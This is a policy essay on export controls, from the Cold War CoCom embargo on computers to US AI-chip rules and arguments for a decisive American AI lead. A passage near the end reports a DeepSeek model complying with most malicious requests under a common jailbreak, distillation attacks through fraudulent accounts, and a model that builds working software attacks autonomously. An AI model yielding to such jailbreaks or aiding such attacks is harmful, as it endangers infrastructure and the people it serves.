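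The Korean War ended this policy. By December 1950 the United States had imposed a complete embargo on China. In 1952 CoCom's members made their controls on China stricter than those on the Soviet Union and set up a China Committee (CHINCOM) to run them. Officials called the difference the "China differential". Under heavy pressure from the US Defense Secretary, Japan agreed to follow the even stricter American embargo. This was a sacrifice, since American officials estimated that China accounted for 18 per cent of Japan's exports and 25 per cent of its imports. Non-communist countries' share of China's trade fell from 71 per cent in 1950 to 26 per cent in 1954.

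After the Korean armistice of 1953, Britain, Japan and other allies saw less reason to bear the cost of the "China differential", the tighter controls on trade with China than with the Soviet Union. European exporters could also send goods to China through Eastern Europe, which made the differential partly pointless. South Korea, Taiwan, South Vietnam and the Philippines felt more threatened and wanted to keep it. In May 1957 Britain announced that it would treat China like the Soviet Union, and other members soon followed. The United States kept its own embargo until 1971, while its allies gained the trade. Japan's trade with China grew from $4.4 million in 1952 to $454 million in 1965, despite a break in relations during that period.

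NSC 41 had a defensive aim, to keep China out of the Soviet camp. By June 1957 the American aim had changed, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff defended the differential as a way "to retard" China's industrial growth. Britain and Japan had accepted the stricter controls as a response to a war, and had no comparable interest in keeping China poor.

It is hard to tell whether the differential helped to divide China from the Soviet Union. The differential made China depend on Soviet supplies, and Soviet officials caused resentment by delaying military orders and vetoing industrial projects. But the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960, three years after the differential ended. Supporters of pressure can therefore attribute the split to China's dependence, while those who favor trade can argue that China broke away once it had other partners.

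According to *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025), CoCom introduced a second, narrower differential in 1969 to hinder China's nuclear weapons tests. By 1975 it covered only computers. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, members began to treat China more favourably than the Soviet Union. According to Gray, 95 per cent of American licence applications to CoCom in 1985 concerned China.

### Computers and the moving threshold

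CoCom began controlling computer exports in 1958. The Soviet Union had been among the first countries to build a computer, as Goodman notes in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, but it could not produce them in large numbers. The CIA estimated that Soviet factories made 800 computers in 1970, while American companies made 16,000.

The embargo on large computers loosened with détente. In the late 1960s the British firm ICL negotiated to sell two machines to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. The United States vetoed the sale in 1970 because the institute might use them for nuclear weapons calculations. Prime Minister Edward Heath complained to President Nixon, who agreed to the sale in 1971 on condition that Britain could check how the institute used the machines. Cain, in *Computers and the Cold War*, sees the sale as part of a wider bargain in which Washington kept Britain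 in CoCom by letting it sell its slower computers.

The historian Mario Daniels describes the resulting system in *Safeguarding Détente* (reprinted by DAAD, 2024). Western specialists could visit the largest computers monthly for up to ten years. Operators had to record every computation and give the records to the local US embassy. Sellers limited the stock of spare parts, so that a computer would eventually break down if the buyer broke the rules, and sometimes reduced its power before delivery. Soviet leaders wanted the computers badly enough to accept these conditions, including inspections on Soviet soil, from 1971, although they refused to admit foreign nuclear inspectors until 1986.

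Chinese leaders had more choice of suppliers and accepted less monitoring. In 1975 a French subsidiary of the American firm Control Data sought permission to sell China a Cyber 172 computer for oil exploration. China refused on-site inspections, and France pressed Washington for a decision. According to Gong, the United States settled in 1976 for a company technician who would stay for eighteen months without unrestricted access to the computer.

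Officials used a computer's "processing data rate", a measure of how fast it handles data, to decide whether it was too powerful to sell. In 1974 the United States raised the level above which it would probably refuse a licence from 8 million to 32 million bits a second. Ten years later CoCom raised its ceiling by half, to 48 million bits a second, while tightening controls on designs, according to the news report *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*. If the speed available at a given price doubled every three years, ordinary computers would have become about ten times faster over the same decade. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

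In 1991 a National Academies panel called the fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and proposed thresholds that would rise with technical progress. A fixed threshold would halt the rival's progress if members could enforce it, while a rising one would only keep the gap roughly steady. In practice, a fixed threshold eventually fails because the machines above it become too common to control.

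### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that CoCom had banned. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the sale passed as legal because Norway's trade ministry listed Kongsberg's goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that the rules allowed. The suppliers kept adjusting the software at the Soviet site until 1984. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, which used them to make quieter submarine propellers that made the submarines much harder for NATO to track.

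American investigators uncovered the sale in 1987, and the United States imposed trade sanctions on the suppliers. Such a strong response was unusual. Galeev and Sastry say that governments overlooked most evasions of the embargo, including smuggling that helped Soviet missile design. They attribute the anger at Toshiba partly to American worries about Japanese competition.

Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviet buyers down but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. French officials later said their machines had been only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom hadn't worked very well anyway. Embargoes that depend on many suppliers generally have this weakness, because each supplier loses sales by obeying and has less reason to obey once it thinks others are cheating.

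### Lind and Mastanduno's three lessons

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) compares CoCom with the American controls on China since the first Trump administration. For CoCom, Lind and Mastanduno use histories and government documents, and for the present they add their own interviews with officials and executives. They argue that CoCom ran into serious trouble even though conditions for cooperation were better than they are today, so they expect today's controls to do worse.

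The first lesson of the embargo is that controls spread. Civilian technology also supports armies, so officials keep finding more of it to restrict. In 1976 a Pentagon report recommended controlling the know-how behind products as well as the products, and the Defense Department then listed fifteen broad areas of technology. By 1981 a federal committee was screening Soviet scientists' visas for academic conferences, according to Brookings' *What the Cold War can teach Washington about Chinese tech tensions*. Presidents also used controls to punish Soviet conduct, such as the trial of a dissident. Members of Congress publicised any export that seemed to help the Soviet army, which made officials reluctant to lift any controls.

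The size of CoCom's own list only partly fits this lesson. An estimate reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment gives 86 embargoed items in November 1949 and 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, falling to 170 by August 1954 and 149 in 1976. The count is crude because a single item could cover a whole class of machines, but it suggests that the list grew in a crisis and that allies could get it cut afterwards. American proposals later expanded it again. CoCom's unanimity rule gave allies a say that they lack today, when Washington sets its own rules and negotiates with governments one by one.

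The second lesson is that technology leaks. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers worked on acquiring Western technology, sixty of them at the consulate near Silicon Valley. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Using documents from a Soviet defector, the Pentagon calculated that such efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. This is good evidence that technology got past the embargo, but investigators could count only what got through, not the purchases that the embargo prevented.

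The third lesson is that allies bear costs from an embargo and defect from it. After Poland's government declared martial law in 1981, President Reagan tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline by extending American sanctions to their sales. Margaret Thatcher, otherwise Reagan's closest ally, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their firms to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. Yet the alliance survived, and CoCom outlasted the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno make the stronger point that allies now have more trade at stake. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

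### How much the embargo delayed Soviet computing

An embargo can leak badly and still slow a rival down. Galeev and Sastry, who describe many of the same failures, conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, also concludes that the embargo put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. The best measure of the gap comes from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), which compared the dates when the United States and the Soviet Union first delivered equivalent civilian products.

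| Technology | American lead |
| --- | --- |
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 years |
| Magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |

The analysts would have added several more years to account for quality and quantity. For example, almost 100,000 minicomputers from a single American company's line were in use by the end of 1981, while the main Soviet line produced perhaps 1,500 a year. Another American estimate, in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet military technology about five years behind in general and up to fifteen in some areas of computing.

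These figures don't show how much of the gap the embargo caused. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export controls, wrote in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years, but he was judging his own programme. The economist Philip Hanson concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Neither assessment shows how large the lead would have been without controls.

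The CIA blamed the lag mainly on the Soviet system. Factory managers had to meet quotas and gained little from taking risks, secrecy kept engineers from learning about one another's work, and officials feared that computers would loosen their control of information. Ministries also competed for the same foreign computers. Even complete factories supplied from abroad could perform poorly. In 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a plant in Yerevan that could make 120 million bits of computer memory a year, and that same year the firm stopped making that kind of memory itself. The plant made fewer than 8 million bits in its first eighteen months, under 5 per cent of capacity, because the quality of Soviet metals was too low.

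But the same analysts expected Soviet progress to depend heavily on acquiring Western technology, and said that complete factories or detailed know-how could narrow particular gaps for a time. If they were right, withholding those things must have had some effect.

Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that Western controls and Soviet decisions made each other's effects worse. In 1967 the Soviet government chose to import and copy foreign computers, and diverted resources from its own designs. It did so within months of an American decision to license production lines for low-performance computers to Eastern Europe. The main Soviet mainframes became copies of IBM's, and arrived seven to eight years after the originals. On this account, the computing gap widened because the West sold enough to make copying attractive while holding back its best machines. A complete embargo might have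 forced Soviet engineers to keep developing their own.

### Applying CoCom's record to AI chips

One can't judge from CoCom how well export controls work in general, because the Soviet Union had a planned economy and faced an embargo for the whole period, and either could have held back its technology. Separating their effects would require a similar planned economy without an embargo, or a market economy under one. China in the 1980s doesn't separate them either, because Western governments relaxed their controls while China was reforming its economy. The embargo may have mattered less than central planning, or it may have mattered a great deal because central planning left Soviet industry unable to replace what it could not buy.

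The embargo's lessons about suppliers apply better to current controls on China than its lessons about the target. Any government that needs other countries' help to restrict technology will face commercial rivals, thresholds that go out of date and allies who feel less threatened than it does. But how much the controls hurt depends on what the target can do for itself, and Chinese firms are much better than Soviet firms were at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it.

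AI also needs much more hardware than most Cold War uses of computers did. The CIA thought that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects and that shortages mainly hurt other users. A few smuggled machines could meet a weapons designer's needs. Training and running frontier models takes many thousands of chips, so controls that let small shipments through could still limit AI, provided they stop large ones and the target country cannot make enough chips itself.

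Lind and Mastanduno argue that controls like CoCom's work best at first, before the target adapts, and they expect the rivalry with China to last for decades. If they are right, CoCom's gradual weakening is a serious warning. But some AI strategists expect the decisive period to last only a few years. In that case, a delay of two to five years could decide a race to superintelligence, even though it made little difference in a Cold War that lasted more than four decades.

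## Chip controls and the revival of containment, 2017–2024

CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, and for more than two decades China could buy most of what the chip industry made. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, American rules before 2018 let firms across the supply chain sell there, which earned those firms revenue and helped China develop some competitive capabilities of its own. US officials assumed a lead of a couple of generations was enough. Between 2018 and 2024 they gave up that assumption for the chips AI needs, and strategists began writing about containment again.

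### China's AI plan, Huawei and the "Longer Telegram"

China's State Council, the national cabinet, issued its plan for AI in July 2017 (English text in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The council called AI "a new focus of international competition". It set targets for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). The council also admitted that China lagged in core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips.

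The plan's aim was offensive, because a country that intends to move from behind into first place is trying to change the distribution of power. The council described the plan partly as protection in an international situation that it found increasingly complex.

The United States first acted against individual companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks and recovered only after President Trump agreed to a new settlement. In May 2019 the department put Huawei, a much larger company, on its Entity List of foreign buyers who need a licence for American goods. It added several Chinese AI firms in October.

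Huawei could still buy chips that factories in Taiwan made to its own designs. In 2020 the Commerce Department blocked these purchases with a foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology or software. Because nearly every advanced chip factory used American tools, Washington could restrict their sales to Huawei without the unanimous agreement that CoCom had required.

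In January 2021 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *The Longer Telegram*, a China strategy by an anonymous former official. The title refers to Kennan's telegram of 1946. *The Longer Telegram* praises Kennan's method of studying how the rival's system worked and building a policy around it, but rejects his conclusion for China. Chinese leaders had spent more than a decade studying why the Soviet Union fell, and their party had proved much better at surviving. The paper argues that it is risky to bet on the party's collapse and self-defeating to call for its overthrow, because such calls would unite the party behind Xi Jinping.

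The proposed strategy was instead to exploit divisions within the party elite. The United States would rebuild its strength at home and combine its power with that of its allies. It would threaten force if China crossed any of a short list of red lines, such as attacking Taiwan, and would compete hard on most other issues. Chinese leaders would see that the balance of power was no longer shifting in their favor and decide, with or without Xi, to return to their "pre-2013 path" of working within the American-led order.

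The strategy's red lines are meant to deter, but the rest of it is closer to compellence because it requires China to stop things it is already doing. It looks defensive because it would restore an earlier status quo. The strategy also called for keeping American military dominance in every theatre and technology, including AI. It depends on Xi's critics being able to act, which looked less likely after October 2022, when Xi took a third term as party leader and filled the top leadership with allies.

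Much of the argument was about AI. The author estimated that China was three to seven years behind in chips, depending on the type, and explained that Chinese firms had concentrated on AI applications because they could freely import chips.

Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on AI and security. *Chapter 14* of its final report, published in March 2021, covers the protection of technology. The commissioners wanted export controls both to stop sensitive sales and to "slow competitors' efforts to develop indigenous industries" with defence uses. They recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan normally refuse to sell China advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. They asked for much less on finished AI chips, mainly steps to prevent their use in human rights abuses. US policy went well beyond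 this within eighteen months.

### Why chips became the point of control

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and people can move. Compute depends on chips, which are physical objects that few factories can make, so a government can count them and stop them at a border.

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip from 2020, can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but in practice achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. One A100 would take about 1,600 years to train the model, and 16,000 would take about five weeks. A developer with a quarter as many could finish in about five months, so a moderate shortage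 delays training a model of a given size but does not prevent it. A shortage is more damaging when the leader keeps training larger models, or when the same chips also have to serve customers.

The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so they need fast connections as well as fast processors. Memory also limits speed. To generate each token with a typical model, the processor has to read all the model's parameters from memory. At two bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and memory that delivers 2 terabytes a second can supply them only about fourteen times a second, however fast the processor is. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor.

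In the early 2020s, a few firms dominated each stage of advanced chip production, and almost all of them were in the United States or allied countries and territories.

| Stage | Leading firms | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea |
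| Lithography machines | ASML, with Nikon in older types | Netherlands, Japan |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

ASML is the only firm that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Each machine produces light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second, and steers that light with extremely smooth mirrors. Copying a machine would also mean copying the work of ASML's specialist suppliers. ASML depends on American parts. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* includes light sources from Cymer, an American firm that ASML owns, among the critical components.

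A new factory that buys the same machines as an established one can still perform much worse, because engineers improve the process in small increments over years of running it. These improvements matter because making an advanced chip takes around a thousand steps. Raising the success rate of each step from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would raise the share of working chips from 37 to 90 per cent.

No single government controls this supply chain. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Ball (2025) called it a collective effort by the United States and its allies. The United States can use its foreign direct product rules to make foreign firms comply, but those firms and their governments still bear the cost of lost sales.

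### Sullivan's speech of September 2022

President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced the change of policy in a speech on 16 September 2022 (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" approach, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For technologies as foundational as advanced logic and memory chips, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He argued that computing multiplies progress across science, industry and the armed forces, and that the United States faced a competitor willing to devote almost unlimited resources to overtaking it.

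The old approach had a stopping point, because once the United States was two generations ahead, China could advance at the same speed without causing alarm. The new aim of making the lead as large as possible had no such point, since the United States would try to widen it whenever it could. Judged by what would satisfy the state pursuing it, the aim for chips had become offensive.

Parts of Sullivan's speech count against this reading. He spoke of preserving an American edge, and much of the speech was about investment at home, including $52 billion for the domestic chip industry under the CHIPS and Science Act. A country that extends its lead through its own investment does not interfere with anyone else. But Sullivan also praised the sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine because they had shown that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and gradually degrade their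 forces, and he did not say that such measures should be used only after an invasion.

I think US officials had a defensive motive but adopted an offensive aim because they did not know how large a lead over China would be safe. Mearsheimer reasons the same way about why states seek power. Chinese leaders could see the offensive aim but could not verify the defensive motive behind it.

### The rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024

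Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department turned the new approach into rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages from 7 October and had four main parts:

- Exporters needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them, and officials would normally refuse.
- A licence was also necessary for many goods bound for Chinese supercomputers.
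- The United States restricted tools for Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, memory chips (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers.
- American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to support such factories, even with foreign goods.

The bureau cited China's military modernisation, nuclear weapons design and surveillance. It also said that the ability to make these chips in China would itself be contrary to American interests. The rule therefore targeted China's chip industry as well as its chip purchases, as the commission had recommended in 2021.

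Officials argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which companies and the armed forces share technology, made it hard to tell civilian from military uses. In the 1970s Western governments had addressed a similar concern by inspecting the computers they sold. The 2022 rule generally blocked sales, which left Chinese buyers little chance to earn access through good conduct. Foreign-owned factories in China could still get licences case by case.

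A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 does 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and transfers data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same with its next chip, the H100, and sold the version with the slower connection as the H800.

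The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the transfer rate, so that a score of 4,800 triggered the controls by itself. The bureau added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop firms from combining many smaller chips. A score of 1,600 also triggered the controls if the density was at least 5.92. A lower tier covered data-centre chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

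| Chip | Score | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Allowed | Allowed |

After the update, Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and it fell just below both parts of the lower tier. Its processing score was about 15 per cent of the H100's. The V100 of 2017, two generations older than the H100, had scored 2,000, so the new limit allowed China about the same raw speed as the old sliding scale would have. But the old limit would have risen with each generation. If the best chips doubled in speed every two years and officials did not change the limit, the H20's score would fall below 4 per cent of the best chip's by 2027.

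The 2023 update also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries. Officials would usually approve sales there, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. This stopped Chinese companies from simply buying through foreign subsidiaries.

Businesses complained that the rules arrived without warning. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) reports that officials said they put the rules into effect before the public comment period ended partly to prevent stockpiling. The bureau argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools.

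In December 2024 officials extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking tools. They had reason to worry about memory, because the H20's was faster than the H100's, which made the H20 well suited to running models. The new rule covered HBM that delivered more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included all HBM then in production. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) also reports controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools, and 140 additions to the Entity List. In the rule's summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) said that new foreign direct product rules were meant "to impair the capability to produce" advanced chips, an aim that seems to go beyond holding a lead.

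CSIS describes the United States as denying China first the chips, then the tools to make them, and then the parts to make the tools. The denial of tools was far from complete. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that country-wide controls had kept only the most advanced equipment out of China, while toolmakers continued to supply vast quantities of other highly capable machines.

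### "Small yard, high fence"

Sullivan called the policy "small yard, high fence". The United States would strictly guard a few critical technologies and leave most trade with China alone. In June 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the fence could never be too high but the yard could become too large, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment*.

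The size of the "yard" (the range of technologies controlled) is hard to keep separate from the height of the "fence" (the strictness of the controls). Strict controls on one chip create demand for the nearest uncontrolled substitute, such as the A800, and officials then have to extend the controls or accept weaker ones. The range of controlled technologies grew each year from 2022 to 2024. Lind and Mastanduno's first lesson from CoCom, that controls spread, fits this record well, although most of the growth followed a single supply chain. China could still buy older types of chips, rent computing from third parties and use open-source technology.

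Allies' commercial interests limited how strict the controls could be. The United States acted first in 2022 and then pressed Japan and the Netherlands to follow, which gave Chinese factories time to order Japanese and Dutch machines in bulk. Japan worried that China might cut off critical minerals. In July 2024 the Biden administration considered using a foreign direct product rule to stop Japanese and Dutch firms from servicing machines already in China, but it reportedly planned to exempt them after allies and industry resisted.

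The institute's analysts nevertheless judged that the benefits of "tech containment" outweighed its drawbacks. They thought the controls would probably delay China rather than stop it for good, and that the United States should use the time to rebuild its chip industry, strengthen Taiwan and organise its allies. They feared that controls were becoming a substitute for that work. Their version of containment also doesn't explain how it would end, as Kennan's did. A strategy of delay has no obvious result unless officials say how much time they need and what they will have finished by then.

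### Does the Soviet case fit?

The most obvious difference between China and the Soviet Union is trade. *The Longer Telegram* gives Australia as an extreme case, since China took 30 per cent of Australian exports in 2019 and losing that market could shrink Australia's economy by 8.5 per cent. American chip firms also relied on Chinese sales to pay for the research that kept them ahead, so an embargo meant to protect their lead could weaken it.

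In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, makes a broader case against containment. He argues that denying China chips speeds up its search for replacements, and that once it has them the United States will have less to bargain with. Supporters of controls can reply that China wanted its own chips anyway, as the 2017 plan shows. Both points have some merit, because the Chinese government wanted self-sufficiency before the controls, but Chinese companies mostly preferred Nvidia. The controls changed the companies' incentives more than the government's goals.

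Interdependence can also deter war, because a country that depends on imports has more to lose from a war that cuts them off. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, asks whether the United States and its partners should restrict chipmaking tools more widely so that China keeps depending on imported chips. This strategy works only if the partners keep selling China the chips, so a government can't combine it for long with a policy of denying China those same chips.

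Graylin also objects that the race has no finish line, because AI improves gradually and rivals copy each advance. Even the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. I think this is a good argument against expecting permanent dominance from reaching AGI first, but a weaker one against containment, because Kennan's version never depended on a decisive moment. Gradual progress could still produce a lasting lead if AI systems speed up AI research.

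His point about military use is stronger. Certifying a model for classified American military work can take more than twelve months, and he says Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. If so, the American armed forces may have no lead even when an American laboratory is twelve months ahead. That would be a reason to certify models faster, whatever happens to the chip controls.

The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* shares several passages with Graylin's essay, so the two are not really independent. It does offer a different Cold War model, the arms control agreements that steadied relations with the Soviet Union. Limits on chips and data centres might be verifiable, like limits on missile launchers, but limits on what unreleased models can do would be much harder to verify.

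The last dispute is about who builds AI. State ministries built Soviet weapons, whereas Graylin describes Chinese AI as the work of many companies that compete mainly with one another. He says neither government knew much about the innovations of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, before it became famous in January 2025. Sullivan has since replied to this kind of argument in *Foreign Affairs*, writing that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms". The 2017 plan partly supports both views, since the State Council wanted companies to choose the technology and also wanted results to pass freely between civilian and military users. Graylin accepts that the state can direct these companies when it sees a critical national interest.

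Private ownership of Chinese companies matters less when chip controls are meant to keep chips from the Chinese army than when they are meant to compel Beijing to change its behaviour. A chip that never reaches a Chinese company cannot help the army, whoever owns the company. But controls meant to compel Beijing put much of the pressure on firms that do not decide China's policy on Taiwan or nuclear forces.

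## Strategies for a decisive lead in AI, 2014–2026

When Sullivan called for the largest possible lead in chips, he did not say how large a lead would be worth having or what Americans could do with it. Writers in and around the AI laboratories had a more definite answer. They expected AI to speed up its own development so much that a country slightly ahead at the right moment could become far stronger than every other. The argument has four premises:

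1. AI systems speed up AI research.
2. A small lead in AI therefore grows into a large one.
3. A large lead in AI becomes military and economic power.
4. The leader can then set terms for its rivals.

If all four premises hold, a country that comes second may never get another chance, and the leading country has good reason to widen its lead while it can. The argument also depends on the leader staying in control of its own AI, a premise its proponents rarely list.

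### From Bostrom to a coalition of democracies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the first two premises in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made "decisive strategic advantage" a common term. He treated the speed of AI's improvement as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by how hard it is to improve further. Once AI supplies most of the effort, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. If the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took only days, one project would probably complete it before any other had begun, whereas several projects would probably go through it together if it took decades. Bostrom feared that a race would lead developers to neglect safety, and he wanted superintelligence built for the benefit of everyone, not as an American bid for dominance.

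Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) turned the argument into a national strategy. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and by then had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He wanted much stricter security because he thought American laboratories were handing their secrets to China "on a silver platter". He also thought no start-up could handle superintelligence and predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, though the leading laboratories are still private companies.

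Aschenbrenner's plan ended with a bargain. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Washington would offer not to interfere in China's internal affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, Beijing would accept rules against the spread of superintelligence. The plan would greatly change the distribution of power but leave the Communist Party in charge of China.

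Later in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar strategy with a more ambitious goal in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, build AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking tools. It would use the resulting AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy (the "carrot"). He hoped that as more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually find it better to "give up competing with democracies" than to fight a superior opponent.

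Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand for good. He also wanted AI tools that autocracies could not block, which might help dissidents organise against their rulers. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article in the Journal of Political Risk, treated this as the main point.

Amodei described the coalition in more detail in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking tools with one another, deny them to adversaries, and defend one another with AI-run cyberdefences and drones. They would also have to renounce AI-powered repression at home, but would otherwise keep full authority over their own affairs. Ideally, every country would join. If some refused, the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them. Kennan's containment had relied on waiting for a rival to change,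 but Amodei's coalition would also try to steadily increase the disadvantages of staying outside.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, is the most detailed version of the strategy from a leading laboratory. According to the paper, democracies have far more compute than China, but the best American models are only an estimated "several months" or more ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic attributes the small gap in models partly to China's talented researchers and partly to Chinese laboratories smuggling American chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. In one smuggling case, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

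Anthropic argues that closing both channels could secure a lead of 12–24 months. It describes competition on four fronts: which countries build the most capable models (intelligence), which use AI best at home, which supply it to the rest of the world, and which stay politically stable through the economic upheaval (resilience). Anthropic considers intelligence the most important because better models also help with adoption and sales. The paper mentions resilience but doesn't develop it. The two scenarios differ mainly as follows.

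| | Scenario one: the US acts | Scenario two: it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | US models 12–24 months ahead, and the lead is growing | Chinese models only a few months behind |
| Adoption at home | Rapid use of AI brings unprecedented growth | China puts slightly weaker models to better use |
| Global distribution | Chinese firms compete only in a narrow group of autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
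| Cyber operations | Democracies find and fix weaknesses first | Chinese hackers gain more access to infrastructure in the US and elsewhere |

To reach scenario one, Anthropic asks the US government for three kinds of measures. First, it wants tighter controls on smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking tools, with more money for enforcement. Second, it wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and the government to help laboratories share information about them. Third, it wants the Trump administration to keep promoting exports of American AI, so that Chinese suppliers find fewer markets. The last two would directly help Anthropic's business by making its models harder to copy and easier to sell, which is a reason to check the company's evidence carefully, though the measures could still be good policy.

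The urgency comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software flaws and combine them into working attacks without human help. With it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the flaws.

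Anthropic also argues for a large lead on safety grounds. It expects laboratories in a close race to release models sooner and test them less, and governments to avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. It reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test using a common jailbreak (a method of getting round a model's safeguards), a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These results are good evidence that Chinese laboratories took fewer precautions, but not that they did so because the race was close.

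### Is it defensive to defend an advantage?

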